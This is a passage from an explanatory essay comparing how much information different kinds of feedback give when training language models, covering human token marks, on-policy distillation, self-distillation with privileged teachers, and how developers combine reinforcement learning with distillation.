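- If each token has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a full set of marks gives up to 0.286 bits per token, or 57 bits.

The last figure is too high, partly because errors are rarely independent. Suppose the ten wrong tokens always form two phrases of five tokens each. There are 18,336 ways to place them in the answer, so the marks give at most about 14 bits.

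Unreliable marking lowers the ceilings further, because an unmarked token may be an error that the annotator missed. Suppose an annotator finds a third of the wrong tokens, roughly the share implied by the agreement between professional translators, and never marks a correct one. The information about which tokens are wrong then falls from 57 bits to 15. If the annotator also marks 1% of the correct tokens, it falls to 10 bits.

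Comparisons are unreliable too. Yan and colleagues found that two experts chose the same translation about 62% of the time. If one translation is really better and the experts are equally likely to recognize it independently, each is right about 75% of the time, and a comparison gives only 0.18 bits of information. On these assumptions, unreliability reduces the information from both kinds of feedback to a little under a fifth of its maximum, and the marks still give more than 50 times as much as the comparison. Marking can also add little work when annotators have to read both answers closely anyway.

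But feedback with more information doesn't guarantee a better model. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, most of the information was in the positions of the marks, which accounted for very little of the benefit.

### Which bits matter

Reinforcement learning often improves a model within tens or hundreds of steps, even though each step supplies few bits of information. A likely reason is that bits measure how surprising a signal is, not how useful it is. Likelihood training supplies 1.7 bits for any word to which the model gave a probability of 0.3, whether the word is a harmless synonym or a vital fact. A verdict on the finished answer supplies at most 1 bit, but it concerns what the developer wants to improve.

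Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. A supervised example doesn't show which of its features made the solution correct, so the model has to learn the wording along with the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, helpful features correlate with the reward, and irrelevant ones cancel out over many fresh samples.

This argument has limits that Ord could accept. A few bits can redirect a model that already has the necessary knowledge, but they can't teach a model a language. Ord also grants that many bits in ordinary text are nearly worthless, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His main prediction is that reinforcement learning will produce strong skills in the areas developers train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining gave.

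Three experiments would help to decide how much the counts matter:

- Morris and colleagues' supervised examples did not come from the model itself, so the source of the text could explain some of the gap. Researchers could repeat the test with the model's own correct solutions, either reusing a fixed set or sampling new ones at each step. If irrelevant wording is the problem, the fixed set should need a much larger adapter.
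- To test Ord's prediction, researchers could train two models to the same score on a target task, one with examples and one with rewards, and compare them on many unrelated tasks.
- A third experiment would keep the model's own samples and the target behavior the same and change only how much feedback each sample receives.

Thinking Machines Lab has run something close to the third experiment, using a teacher model to provide the feedback.

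### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output. Ordinarily the teacher writes the texts and the student imitates them. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher grades. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
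2. The teacher processes the finished answer once and computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens. It doesn't write anything.
3. Each token gets an advantage, Aₜ = log π_teacher(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log π_student(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).
4. A policy gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose after "Paris, the capital of" the student gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Canada" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.001. If the student writes "Canada", the advantage is log(0.001/0.3) = −5.7. If it writes "France", the advantage is log(0.98/0.6) = +0.5. The negative of the advantage, averaged over the student's own choices, is the KL divergence from student to teacher, so training stops changing the student once its probabilities match the teacher's.

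This is very close to what nostalgebraist proposed, with a model in place of the annotator. Each token has its own label, and the horizon is one because the post reports no benefit from counting later tokens. The teacher can also grade every new sample, so the labels don't go out of date as the student changes. Unlike a mark on "Canada", the teacher's probabilities also determine which tokens should gain the probability that others lose.

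In one example, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as an arithmetic problem. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the mistaken phrases but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. A careful annotator might well mark the same places.

The post cites results from the Qwen team on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to raise a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The difference in score is only two problems, and Robert and Qader warn that scores on such small tests can vary by up to 15 points between runs of the same model, so the tenfold difference in compute is more informative.

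In Thinking Machines Lab's own replication, the model's score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that further supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate the supervised examples. It extrapolated the supervised figure because nobody ran that training to 70%.

The most relevant comparison used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and the copy reached the same level in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less compute. Grading every token made learning much faster, which supports the view that the number of bits matters, at least when all of them concern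 the behavior the developer wants.

But the teacher had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. If that training took 100 units of compute, distillation brings the total to 101 or 102. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, which distillation can then copy without repeating the failed attempts. In another test, a student nearly matched its teacher after training on 5,120 answers to a single math problem, so nearly all of the information must have come from the teacher rather than the problem.

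A teacher model grades each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it, but the teacher's choice may not suit the student. A teacher that is good at proofs by contradiction will give "Suppose not" a high probability even if the student usually fails after that opening. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities the student didn't gain from its earlier training.

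Teaching human preferences this way requires a teacher model that already writes the way people want, because the student moves toward the outputs the teacher makes probable, including its bad habits. Human judgments are still necessary, but developers can reuse them for every later student.

### A model as its own teacher

A model can teach itself if its teaching copy has more information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on the model's own answer, such as an error message from a program. The model writes an answer y to a question x and receives feedback f. The same model then processes the question and the feedback together and recomputes its probabilities at every position in y. Each possible next token v gets the advantage

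Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

In one example, the model writes a function to return the numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives lower probabilities to the part of the code that sets the end of the range. A person could therefore write a plain comment, and the model could turn it into token labels. But the experiments used automatic feedback, so they don't show how well this works with human comments.

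On recent programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many samples. In science and tool-use tasks where the only feedback was whether an answer was correct, the method used one of the model's own correct answers as feedback on its failed attempts. It averaged 70.2% on these tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology.

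The method may outperform GRPO because it uses more informative feedback and because it assigns that feedback to particular tokens. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same one. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without being divided among tokens. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further.

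Self-distillation can also learn from problems the model has never solved, where GRPO has no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones. On very hard programming questions, training on the feedback from each failed attempt found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The method depends on a capable model, though. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse than with GRPO. When the teacher was the latest version of the student, training diverged, with a best score of 36.1%. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and a teacher kept close to its starting point reached 50.6%.

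### What the teacher can't pass on

Another version shows the teaching copy a worked solution. Robert and Qader report that it matched GRPO in mathematics using one answer per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens. Each training step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO, so the saving comes from needing fewer steps.

A teacher that is given the solution doesn't have to search for it, so it gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student needs those words when it has to search for the answer itself. In one experiment described in the review, self-distillation raised the share of problems that a model solved on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. In another, self-distillation reduced the scores of reasoning models by up to 17%.

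The student also can't copy choices that depend on information it doesn't have. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the best it can do is match the average over the teachers it might have had. Suppose half the reference solutions to a type of problem use induction and half use contradiction, and each teacher gives the method in its own reference a probability of 90%. The student then learns to choose each method half the time. In the paper's tests, the informed teacher recovered from 77% of failed partial solutions and the student from 37%, so the teacher had a large advantage that the student could not simply copy.

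It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with three Qwen3 models. On problems the 4-billion-parameter model almost never solved, seeing the solution raised its accuracy from 1% to 64%. But when the researchers showed the models partial solutions that already contained an error, they recognized it at most 25.5% of the time, even with the correct solution in front of them. (Answers in the wrong format counted as failures, which explains a small part of this.)

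The largest gains came when the teacher's reasoning mode was on and the student's was off. In this setup, students did better when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution, by 15 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The students had apparently learned to reason more like the model does in its reasoning mode, rather than learning the content of the solutions.

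*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared the teacher's token scores with the locations of known errors. When the teacher had a reference solution, its probabilities at the first error differed from those in the correct text before it by between −0.17 and +0.21 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The scores averaged over a whole answer also couldn't reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones.

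The results improved when a model first wrote a critique that quoted the wrong sentences and explained the errors. With critiques by GPT-5.2 in the teacher's prompt, the effect at the first error rose to between +0.63 and +1.20. With the models' own critiques, it was between +0.13 and +0.54, and larger models generally did better. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error requires comparing the answer with the solution step by step, which a model can do when it writes but not when it only assigns probabilities.

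These findings qualify the comparison with human marks. A grade for every token may contain no information about where the mistake is, even though it looks more detailed than a few highlights from an annotator who has at least searched for the mistake.

### Where developers still use reinforcement learning

In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), every token still gets positive credit if the final answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong. The teacher's probabilities determine only how much credit each token gets, so knowledge of the solution can no longer determine which tokens training reinforces. But the model still learns nothing when all the answers in a group are wrong.

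Other developers use reinforcement learning first and distillation afterward. For the language model *Motif 3* (2026), developers trained specialists with GRPO and then distilled seven specialists into one general model. During distillation they switched off the task rewards, and each specialist graded the general model's answers in its own field. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model that was likewise trained only to match them. Each specialist has 250 billion parameters, so they can't all fit on the processors at once and the software has to swap them in and out.

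The alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train one model on all the tasks at once. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) compares the two approaches and identifies limited generalization as a weakness of distillation. A merged model can reproduce the specialists' behavior on the prompts used for distillation without learning everything it would have learned from training on the tasks directly with reinforcement learning.

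The programming company Cursor uses both kinds of feedback in the same training run. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its coding model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one episode, and a single bad step hardly affects the final reward. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message but may still finish the task.

Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It trains the model toward those probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole episode. Like an annotator's mark, the hint shows where something went wrong, but it also steers the model toward a better choice. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as to tool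 errors. It reports no results for the same training without hints, so their contribution to the finished model is unknown.
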